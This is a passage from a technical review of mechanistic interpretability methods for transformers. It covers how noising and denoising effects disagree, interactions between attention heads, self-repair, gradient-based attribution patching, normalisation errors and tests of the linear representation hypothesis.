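The last factor is the largest curvature in any direction at any point in the parallelogram. The interaction is therefore small if the component barely changes between the prompts, if the rest barely changes, or if the later layers are nearly linear over that range. It is exactly zero if either change is zero, or if $\Psi$ is the sum of a term that depends only on how far the component has moved and a term that depends only on the bypass, as it is when $\Psi$ is linear plus a constant.

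These conditions are sufficient for the interaction to be zero but not necessary, because positive curvature in one part of the parallelogram can cancel negative curvature in another. An interaction of zero therefore doesn't prove that the later layers are linear. The later layers of a real transformer aren't linear, since attention weights, MLPs and normalisation all introduce curvature.

A fourth pass measures an interaction directly and is much easier than computing the bound, which requires finding the largest curvature over a parallelogram. The bound is useful for predicting when interactions will matter. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched value of six heads from clean to corrupted, the size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

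### How much the two directions disagree

The formula predicts that noising and denoising will agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are close. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's heads once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

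In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether a single word is singular or plural, and 0.603 for a gender-bias task. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three new names. It was 0.513 for Greater-Than, in which the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. The correlation for these last two tasks was lower in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for Greater-Than in GPT-2 XL.

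The lowest figures probably exaggerate the practical problem. A rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and the order of heads whose effects are all near zero is close to arbitrary. But the heads that matter also change places, as these examples from the indirect-object task show (ranks are out of 144, from most helpful to most harmful):

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Interaction | Noising effect | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
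| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Detects the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

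Head 9.6 is the second most helpful head in one direction and the third most harmful in the other. Head 8.6 moves from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. Heads like 5.5 have almost no denoising effect because they pass on the information that a name has occurred twice, and the corrupted prompts have no repeated name for that information to act on.

The denoising effects also varied a lot from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the effect was larger than the absolute value of its average. The averages are still precise, because they were taken over 1,000 pairs.

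Choosing nearly identical prompts can avoid the problem, but only for those prompts. In earlier work, Vig and colleagues found that the two effects almost matched when the prompts differed by one pronoun, so they assumed that there was no interaction. The formula explains their finding, but it doesn't justify the same assumption for other prompts. Close prompts can also hide part of the mechanism. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, a name is still repeated, and all four of the circuit's induction heads (the type that 5.5 belongs to) fall outside the top 26 in the noising ranking.

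### Why benchmarks mostly miss this

To test methods for finding circuits, researchers need networks whose circuits they already know. One source is Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can work out the correct circuit from the program.

Tracr gives each variable in the program its own set of directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to the others, and each operation reads only the variables it uses. Changing one component therefore affects only the operations that use its output. The effects add unless one of those operations combines that output with something else that differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts.

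Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked all 129 Tracr programs in InterpBench, a public benchmark. In 99 of them, no component had an interaction larger than 0.00001 on any pair of inputs. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output. A method that ignores interactions can therefore score very well on these models, and that score is little evidence of how it would do on GPT-2.

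### From one component to a set

Most conclusions in this field are about sets of components. Faithfulness, for instance, depends on the joint effect of ablating everything outside a circuit. Let $Y(C)$ be the output of the clean run after noising every component in the set $C$, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the unpatched output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues expand the joint effect as

$$Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)=\sum_{i\in C}\big[Y(\varnothing)-Y(\{i\})\big]+\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq C\\ |T|\ge 2}}x(T),\qquad x(T)=-\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,Y(R)$$

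The first sum adds up the separate noising effects. The second adds a cross-interaction $x(T)$ for every pair, triple and larger group in the set. For the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit, that comes to 67,108,837 cross-interactions. For two components $A$ and $B$, the definition reduces to another difference-in-differences:

$$x(A,B)=\big[Y(\{B\})-Y(\{A,B\})\big]-\big[Y(\varnothing)-Y(\{A\})\big]$$

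The cross-interaction of $A$ and $B$ is the effect of ablating $A$ when $B$ is also ablated, minus its effect when $B$ is intact. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the one in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, a sum of 0.891. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so their cross-interaction is 0.216, which means that ablating either MLP lowers the score more when the other is already ablated.

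Redundancy makes the single-component interaction negative, because the component matters less when the rest of the network is clean, but it makes the cross-interaction positive, because the component matters more once its partner is gone.

Cross-interactions can occur even when every map in the network is linear. If the input passes unchanged through component $A$, then through component $B$, and then to the output, noising either component destroys the whole signal. The separate effects then sum to twice the joint effect, because both count the same path. Chains like this are common in transformers, so separate noising effects can fail to add even where the later layers are linear.

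When Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave all 144 heads of GPT-2 small their corrupted values, the logit difference fell by an average of 3.68. When they did this to only the 26 heads of the circuit, it fell by an average of 4.75. Ablating all the heads reduced the logit difference less than ablating only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads reverses when the circuit is removed. Ablating them lowers performance by 1.44 while the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit is gone, because they then push towards the wrong name. The difference between those two effects is a cross-interaction of −2.52, which no score for a single head in the intact model would reveal.

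### Self-repair

The backup heads that compensate for ablated Name Movers are the best-known source of interactions. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, traced the compensation in GPT-2 small. Zeroing the outputs of the three Name Movers removed a direct contribution of 2.52 to the logit difference, but the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

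To check that the backups' response caused the repair, the researchers removed the Name Movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. When the researchers instead turned the Name Movers down gradually, in steps of a quarter, the backups' output grew at every step.

The backups account for only part of the change. The direct contribution of the remaining 133 heads went from −0.77 to 0.39, a slightly larger shift than the backups'. Head 10.7 is a likely contributor. It normally pushes against the right answer, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its noising effect changes from −1.25 to 0.27 once the Name Movers are ablated. Some of the apparent repair may therefore come from heads that stop pushing against the right answer.

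Self-repair defeats additivity in a way that separate ablations can't detect. Gong and colleagues measured the following drops in the logit difference:

| Heads set to zero | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Each group looks almost additive, or slightly less than additive, when ablated on its own. Only ablating both groups together shows that each compensates for the loss of the other. Random sets of the same size were roughly additive.

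### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues turned this into a search method. The researcher starts with a set $S$ of components that are already known to matter, such as the three Name Movers. For every other component $u$, the method compares the effect of ablating $u$ when $S$ is present with its effect when $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

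Here $z$ is the vector of logits after ablating the set in the subscript, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the squared size of a change in the logits, weighted by the intact model's token probabilities. Backups get a high score because their effect grows when $S$ is ablated.

The change in $u$'s effect on the logits equals the sum of all interactions that involve $u$ and at least one member of $S$. With three Name Movers, each candidate has seven such interactions, and the method obtains their sum without computing each one separately. Scoring the 141 remaining heads takes 284 runs over the prompts.

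The method scored a randomly chosen backup, from the eight documented ones, above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best standard attribution score from the intact model. This result depended on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage when removed, but with those sets the figure averaged only 40%. Holding the normalisation fixed left about four-fifths of the backups' growth in place, so rescaling explains little of it.

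Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on any measure that scores components one at a time in the intact model. But real backups are not perfectly dormant. A much simpler measure, how closely the size of a head's output tracks that of the Name Movers from prompt to prompt, reached 93% without ablating anything. Gong and colleagues also removed the heads chosen this way along with the Name Movers. This matched the effect of removing the documented backups less closely than removing the heads chosen by their own method did. Still, conditioning is *necessary* for finding backups only in the extreme case covered by the proof.

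The evidence from other models is weaker, since nobody has documented their backups. Gong and colleagues tested eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, on continuing repeated sequences. In each model they removed the four heads most responsible for the behaviour, and then ten more that the method had picked. Removing those ten did between 1.9 and 22 times as much damage as removing ten random heads, but random heads are an easy baseline to beat. Ranking heads by their separate effects in the intact model did better than the method on three of the eight models, and a gradient-based method did about as well on average. In a different test, the method's scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

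The method also needs someone to supply the starting set. It can find the heads that back up the Name Movers only after someone has identified the Name Movers.

### Searching over sets

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) starts from an old puzzle about causes. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw made no difference to whether it broke. Yet she plainly broke it. One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit anything, in which case the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw.

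The equivalent in a network is to patch a set of components while pinning some later ones, called witnesses, to their values from the starting run so that they can't compensate. Since researchers rarely know which components to pin, the method averages over many random choices, and the result is a *witness-integrated set effect*. On the indirect-object task, ordinary noising gives the backups a larger effect (0.74) than the Name Movers (0.14). Using witnesses reverses the order, with 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the Name Movers.

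Trying enough random sets is too slow on large models, so the researchers built a search called JuntaLearner. It keeps a weight for every head, draws sets of heads according to these weights, patches each set, and raises the weights of heads that appear in sets with large effects. The sets start large, to catch effects that need several heads at once, and shrink as training goes on.

They compared the resulting rankings with other methods on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The scores below give extra weight to small circuits. Necessity is the performance lost when the circuit is patched, and specificity is that loss minus the damage patching does to other tasks.

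| Ranking method | Necessity | Faithfulness | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set search, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Set search, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Separate noising effects, keeping the sign | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Separate noising effects, ignoring the sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With one setting per model, searching over sets of heads was barely better than scoring heads one at a time. Keeping the sign of the single-head scores made a much bigger difference. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues also chose the search settings based on how those settings scored, an advantage that the single-head rankings didn't have. However, a single untuned search run beat single-head scoring on all three measures on a public benchmark.

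Pinning witnesses had mixed results. Pinning every eligible component lowered all three scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores. The search's clearest practical advantage is its speed on large models. On the slowest task with Llama, it took about 15 minutes, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, the search was slower than patching.

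These results suggest that interactions matter less for ranking heads than for estimating the size of each head's effect. A ranking can be good enough to build a circuit from even when the heads' individual effects don't add up to their combined effect.

### Checking the total

A cheaper test compares the sum of the separate effects with the total. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, used one on transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. The residual is

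$$R=\text{total effect}-\sum_i \text{separate effect}_i$$

With a finite sample, $R$ will rarely be exactly zero even if the true effects add up. Kendiukhov therefore subtracts the sampling error and uses

$$A=\max\big(0,\;|R|-1.96\,\text{SE}(R)\big)$$

as a lower bound on how far additivity fails, where SE is the standard error. For GPT-2 small's heads this would take 146 passes per pair of prompts. It makes sense to compute the residual for each pair first and then the standard error across pairs, because the total and the separate effects come from the same prompts and their errors are related.

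Kendiukhov made 16 comparisons across three tissues, and $A$ was above zero in 10 of them. The median ratio of $A$ to the size of the total effect was 0.725. Failures of additivity this large make it unsafe to read separate effects as shares of a total, though Kendiukhov acknowledges that 16 comparisons is a small sample. Part of the residual may also come from curvature, and part from chains of components that count the same path more than once. The residual also includes the effects of any parts of the network that the sum leaves out. Comparing the sum with the joint effect of the *same* components avoids this last problem.

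A residual of zero would not show that effects are additive, because the residual is a sum of interactions that can cancel. The indirect-object circuit is close to an example of this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list separate noising effects for its 26 heads that add up to 5.66, while the joint effect is 4.75. The residual is −0.91, about a fifth of the joint effect, which might seem tolerable.

But much larger interactions partly cancel in this total. The S-Inhibition Heads form a chain with the heads that detect the repeated name, and the cross-interactions for those 36 pairs sum to −3.49. The eight pairs between the S-Inhibition Heads and the two Negative Name Movers sum to +2.62, so the two groups together sum to −0.87. If the positive sum had been a little larger, the total could have been zero while dozens of pairs still interacted. Because interactions can cancel in this way, a small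 residual is poor evidence for additivity, although a large one is good evidence against it.

### Removing interactions or reading them

One of two views about interactions is that they contaminate a component's score, which should reflect the component's own contribution. On this view, researchers should use denoising effects, hold compensating components fixed, or divide each interaction among the components involved.

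The Shapley value is the usual way to divide interactions among components. It averages a component's effect over every order in which the components could be added, which gives each member of an interacting group an equal part of that group's interaction. Kendiukhov defines the bias of a separate effect as its distance from the Shapley value. This distance is a sum of such parts plus estimation error. Equal division is a reasonable convention, but no experiment shows that a Name Mover and its backup should get equal parts.

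Some studies don't divide the shared part of an effect between components. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP with its output on another prompt, then held later layers at their original values to see how much of the disturbance this undid. Holding both late attention and late MLPs undid 0.82 of it. They attributed 0.17 to attention alone and 0.57 to MLPs alone, and reported the remaining 0.08 as shared.

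Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead treat interactions as information about how a network works. They point out that removing interactions causes its own errors. Ranking heads by denoising effect pushes eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name out of the top 26, although the Name Movers depend on them. They also found that heads with the same role tend to have similar interactions. Most Name Movers and backups have negative interactions, while the heads that detect the repeated name have positive interactions and almost no denoising effect.

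The sign of a head's interaction is useful, but it only hints at the head's role. Four of the backups behave like Name Movers, and all four have negative interactions, which suggests that they stand in for the Name Movers. Yet for three of them, ablating the Name Movers barely changed their effects. Head 10.2 has an interaction close to zero, but its noising effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers were ablated. Only the joint ablation identified it as a working backup. Researchers could check these patterns because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do. In a network whose functions are spread over many components, each interaction would be a mixture that is hard to interpret.

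Much of the disagreement disappears once researchers state which quantity they are estimating. The noising effect, including the interaction, measures what would happen to the model if a head were removed. Pinning is appropriate for estimating what the head would contribute if nothing could compensate, but the result describes a network that can't respond as the real one does. Reporting the noising effect, the denoising effect and their difference takes little extra work and lets readers choose the measure that fits their question.

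The measured effects also depend on the replacement value and the output measure. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's first MLP ranked first of 24 blocks for recalling facts when they swapped in its output from another prompt, but ninth when they set it to zero. So the effects Gong and colleagues measured with zeros aren't directly comparable with those Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured with corrupted values.

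### The cost of testing everything

There are too many combinations of heads to run them all, and even small groups soon require a large number of runs. Testing all the pairs in GPT-2 small is feasible, but the model also has 487,344 triples. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, which make 523,776 pairs and more than 178 million triples. Each combination needs its own run for every prompt.

Testing every pair of components can also miss interactions among three or more. Suppose that three heads can each do a job alone. Ablating all three destroys the behaviour, but ablating any one or two changes nothing. Every individual effect and pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and a complete table of pairs would show perfect additivity.

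Researchers therefore have to choose which sets to test. The most important is the set that the conclusion is about. To test a claim that a circuit's heads jointly account for a behaviour, they can ablate those heads together, which takes one run per prompt. Conditional co-ablation tests how each candidate interacts with one chosen set, and the compute it needs grows only with the number of candidates. Testing random sets can catch some of the combinations that nobody thought of.

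## Testing linearity in its several meanings

Researchers often rely on linearity to predict the effects of combinations they haven't tested. If a map is linear, its effect on each part determines its effect on any sum of the parts. But papers use "linearity" for at least four different claims, and a network can satisfy one while violating the others.

| Claim | The map in question | A test |
| --- | --- | --- |
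| The readout is linear | From the final residual stream to the logits, with the normalisation frozen | Take a component's output out of the final stream and let the normalisation recompute |
| The model responds linearly to a patch | From one activation to the model's output | Compare the gradient's prediction with exact patching |
| A concept is a direction | From activations to the strength of a concept | Read and steer along the direction on new examples |
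| An algorithm's variables are linear in the activations | From activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm | Try the fitted map on new kinds of prompts; a good fit is not enough |

### Freezing the normalisation

GPT-2's final normalisation, LayerNorm, computes

$$\text{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The only non-linear step is the division by $\sigma$, which direct logit attribution freezes at its value in the original run.

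A component can affect a reading even when its attributed share is zero. Suppose that two components write $(3,0)$ and $(0,4)$, and the normalisation divides their sum by its length. The sum is $(3,4)$, its length is 5, and the reading on the first axis is 0.6. Attribution assigns all of this to the first component. Removing the second component's output leaves $(3,0)$, which has length 3, so the reading rises to 1.0. The second component had therefore lowered the reading by 0.4 by making the vector longer.

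The same error has a general form. Let $r$ be the final stream after subtracting the mean, $c$ the component's part of it, and $u$ the direction for the score, with $\gamma$ included. The direct effect of the component, meaning its effect when nothing but the final normalisation recomputes, is

$$\frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma_r}-\frac{(r-c)\cdot u}{\sigma_{r-c}}=\underbrace{\frac{c\cdot u}{\sigma_r}}_{\text{attributed share}}+\underbrace{(r-c)\cdot u\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_r}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{r-c}}\right)}_{\text{error}}$$

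The error depends on the score from the *other* components and on how much $\sigma$ changes when $c$ is removed. A component with a large output can therefore have a small attributed share and a large error.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for every attention head of GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens. The average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%).

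They also built versions of GPT-2 without this error by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation step at a time. They fine-tuned the model between replacements, because removing every step at once broke it. The modified GPT-2 small predicts held-out web text about as well as the original, with a loss of 3.08 compared with 3.10. A control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation had a loss of 3.01. The attribution error fell to 0% in the modified model, which the formula guarantees once $\sigma$ is constant. It was 58% in the control, so fine-tuning alone did not reduce it.

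A researcher can use these models to check whether a conclusion about GPT-2 depends on frozen normalisation, but they differ from the original networks and are more confident in their predictions. GPT-2 Medium has a few neurons in its last MLP that adjust the model's confidence by changing $\sigma$. Ablating these neurons in the modified version has no effect, so a researcher who studied only that version would miss the mechanism.

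The 49% probably overstates the problem for the example task, because it concerns the logit of a single token. Removing components usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the logits tend to rise together. *Through the Looking Glass* therefore recommends the margin, the target's logit minus that of its strongest competitor. In some models, the effects on the raw logit and the margin were in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" has the same advantage as the margin. However, a change in $\sigma$ still affects both measures, because it rescales the difference between two logits.

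*Through the Looking Glass* also compares attribution with full removal, in which later components recompute as well. The model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, and its 46,080 components are single MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. For each prediction, the experiment removed the components with the largest attributed shares and divided the actual drop in the target's logit by the sum of those shares. The ratio would be 1 if the shares predicted the drop exactly. It was 0.42 for the top 4 components, 0.50 for the top 16 and 0.47 for the top 64.

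The paper attributes the shortfall to self-repair. But a smaller $\sigma$ also offsets some of the drop in the target's logit, so the normalisation may account for part of the shortfall. A researcher can separate the two causes by also computing the direct effect. The direct effect differs from the attributed share only because of the normalisation, and from the full ablation effect only because later components respond.

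Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, write the total error into their equations. If $y(x)$ is the model's preference between two answers and $s_i(x)$ is the attributed share of head $i$, the preference after ablating a set of heads $H$ is

$$y^{\text{abl}}(x)=y(x)-\sum_{i\in H}s_i(x)+\xi_H(x)$$

This is true by definition, because $\xi_H$ is whatever the attributed shares leave out. The assumption is that $\xi_H$ is small. Li and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't follow from the additivity of the residual stream.

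Li and colleagues measured how the preferences of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, change when a prompt contains more of one symbol and less of another. If $\xi_H$ differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two conditions, attribution predicts the effect of ablation on that change to within $\varepsilon$. The error relative to the change $\Delta$ can therefore be as large as $\varepsilon/|\Delta|$. The measured changes ranged from 0.24 to 3.18 depending on the order of the symbols, so for the same $\varepsilon$ this bound is about thirteen times as large for the smallest change as for the largest. Li and colleagues use attribution only to shortlist heads, which they then ablate and patch as a group.

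### Predicting patches from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes. If $M$ is the output, $a$ the current activation and $a+\delta$ the value to patch in, then

$$\text{exact effect}=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \text{estimate}=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

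The estimates for every component take two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients at once. Each estimate is exact if $M$ is linear between $a$ and $a+\delta$.

To test this, a researcher can patch in only a fraction $t$ of the change and follow the output $g(t)=M(a+t\delta)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Attribution patching takes the slope at $t=0$ and assumes that it never changes. Consider an attention head that divides its attention between two positions. It gives one of them the weight $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is that position's score minus the other's. Suppose that a patch moves $s$ from −5 to 5:

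| Fraction of the patch | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual weight | 0.007 | 0.076 | 0.500 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| Gradient's prediction | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.073 |
| Straight line between the endpoints | 0.007 | 0.253 | 0.500 | 0.747 | 0.993 |

The exact effect on the weight is 0.987, and the estimate is 0.066, about fifteen times too small. When the head gives a position almost no weight, small changes to the score barely change that weight, so the gradient is close to zero. The curve and the straight line in the table agree exactly at the halfway point, so checking one intermediate point isn't enough to test for linearity.

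*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of the estimate into a quadratic term and a remainder:

$$\text{exact effect}-\text{estimate}=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2M(a)\,\delta+\text{remainder}$$

The quadratic term takes little compute because it needs only the product of the Hessian with one vector. The paper treats this term as the dominant part of the error. This is reasonable for small patches, since the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size, but the accuracy is less predictable for large ones. In the attention example, the correction raises the estimate from 0.066 to 0.394, which is still less than half of the exact effect. Other methods average the gradient over many values of $t$. Their estimates approach the exact effect as the steps get finer, but each step needs another gradient.

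The curvature in this formula is along the component's own change, whereas interactions come from curvature between that change and a change in the rest of the network. For example, if the output is the product of two activations, it is linear in each, so the gradient exactly predicts the effect of patching either one alone. But the two still interact, because the effect of patching one depends on the value of the other. Close agreement between gradients and patches is therefore not evidence that effects add.

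Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, called layer normalisation "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Scaling the whole residual stream leaves its normalised value unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is zero. If normalisation were the main source of error, attribution patching should work better on models without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts from the indirect-object task, patching the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small. The estimates were no more accurate without normalisation, and were slightly less accurate on average across layers (mean change −0.026, standard deviation 0.082). For these patches, the errors seem to come mainly from the attention weights and MLPs.

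Reliability also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares exact patching with attribution patching in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two methods' effects was only 0.09 and not statistically significant. For one type of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, while exact patching gave a negative one. For the other types, the attribution patching estimates were fairly close in early layers but increasingly too small in later ones.

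A sample of exact patches is the simplest way to find out whether gradients can be trusted for a given model and task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also learns the pattern of errors from such a sample and uses it to correct the estimates for other components or prompts. It counts the computation the sample requires when judging whether the correction is worthwhile. The sample should include some components with small estimates, because researchers often verify only the top of the ranking and would miss a head like the one in the table, which has a large effect but almost no gradient.

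### Holding the selections fixed

*Every Component Is a Lookup* uses a different linear approximation. An attention head's weights select among positions, and an MLP's neuron activations select among the columns of its second matrix. Most of a transformer's non-linearity lies in how it computes these selections. If a researcher freezes them at their values from one forward pass, the network becomes a linear graph, and the researcher can pass credit for the output backwards through it to earlier components without patching or gradients.

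The graph's scores predict some effects well. The researchers subtracted a component's output from the input to all later attention layers, or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. Across five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer between the scores and the measured damage was 0.72 to 0.96. These figures somewhat overstate how well the scores rank components, because the researchers tested five components per layer, chosen to cover the range of scores. Components with similar scores would have been harder to rank. A rank correlation also doesn't show that the predicted sizes are right.

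The graph also recovered connections that Wang and colleagues had established by patching the indirect-object circuit. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each position it could attend to. The S-Inhibition Heads act on the Name Movers' queries. On the graph, they were typically the strongest of the earlier heads feeding those queries and appeared among them on all 100 prompts. Their median rank among the heads feeding the Name Movers' keys was only 10.

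However, these rankings left out the first layer, whose components get a lot of credit on every prompt. To test whether this credit was related to the task, the researchers switched to control prompts in which no name repeats. In layers 2 to 6, the components of the known circuit then appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the relevant connections. The first layer's components appeared about as often as before, so they seem to act more like a constant that the network adds on any prompt. So a large contribution with the selections held fixed is poor evidence that the component is needed for the task. This comparison requires matched control prompts, which the researchers did not have for the Greater-Than task.

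### Concepts as directions

Freezing and gradients are approximations to computations that anyone can run exactly. The linear representation hypothesis is about meaning, so it has no exact run to compare with. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states it for a single property: there is a direction $\hat d$ such that the projection

$$h(x)^\top\hat d$$

of the activation $h(x)$ rises or falls steadily with the presence of the property in the input $x$. The relation has to be monotonic, but it needn't be a straight line.

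*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all the features they use as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent only some features this way. A single counterexample refutes the strong version. The weak version holds if even one feature is a direction, so it does not support a claim about any other concept. A decomposition depends on an intermediate claim, that a particular concept is a direction in a particular layer of a particular model.

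*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. Suppose a researcher reports that the directions for "French" and "plural" are at right angles. Rotating the activation space keeps them at right angles, but stretching it along one axis may not. The claim therefore has a definite meaning only if a stretched copy of the space counts as a different representation.

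A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations, while steering adds a vector to the activations to change what the model does. The best direction for probing may not be the best for steering. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes work that defines the hypothesis separately for inputs and outputs, then links the two definitions with the "causal inner product", a special way of measuring angles. A test of a proposed direction should therefore cover both probing and steering, on examples that were not used to find it.

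Many concepts pass such tests at least roughly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists features, including sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, for which researchers have found a single vector that both predicts the feature and changes the corresponding behaviour. The paper gives two reasons to expect this: networks consist largely of linear maps plus constants, which can easily manipulate anything stored along a direction, and normalisation changes a vector's length much more than its direction.

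The best-known counterexample is the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. If the days are evenly spaced in order around the circle, Tuesday and Sunday have the same projection onto the direction from the center to Monday. No other direction can put the days in order either, because the order has no beginning or end.

Whether the circle of days counts against linearity depends on whether "linear" requires a feature to have one direction or allows several. The circle lies in a plane, and rotating it by a seventh of a turn, which is a linear map, takes each day to the next. The survey of the hypothesis lists circular features as counterexamples to the strong version. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call them multi-dimensional *linear* features. Their statement that nobody had yet found a pretrained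 large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly relies on this broader definition.

Csordás and colleagues found a more serious exception in recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Each symbol has a direction, and the *size* of the vector along it encodes the symbol's position. A linear readout fails on this code. If an "A" in first position adds 1 unit along its direction and an "A" in second position adds 0.1, any linear detector for "A in second position" will respond ten times as strongly to an "A" in first position. The result shows that training can produce such codes, but the networks were small and learned only one task, so it doesn't establish how common these codes are in large language models.

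Sometimes an apparent exception to linearity disappears when researchers redefine the concept. Li and colleagues trained a GPT model on the board game Othello and found a non-linear representation of the board when they described each square as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues later found a linear one by describing each piece as belonging to the current player or the opponent. A test of linearity may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable.

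*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* concludes that the strong claim is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that directions approximate some concepts well over a useful range. Any report of a test should state that range, because a direction that works for small changes may stop working for larger ones. *Beyond Fixed Directions* runs a suitably narrow test. It checks, layer by layer, whether a single direction separates prompts that call for reasoning from prompts that call for recalling facts, and whether the result stays the same after further training.

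A successful test may also be weaker evidence about the individual network than it seems. *Beyond the Black Box* reports a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. Under those conditions, finding the direction can't distinguish between the mechanisms of two networks with the same output probabilities.

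### Fitting an algorithm to a network

Some researchers start from a proposed algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. In causal abstraction, they look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. For the indirect-object task, the algorithm might have a single variable that records whether the giver is the first or the second name mentioned, and output the other name.

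The test works by swapping. Let $\phi$ be an invertible function that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable. The researcher runs a base prompt and a source prompt, and builds the activation

$$h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{variable's coordinates from }\phi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{all others from }\phi(h_{\text{base}})\big)$$

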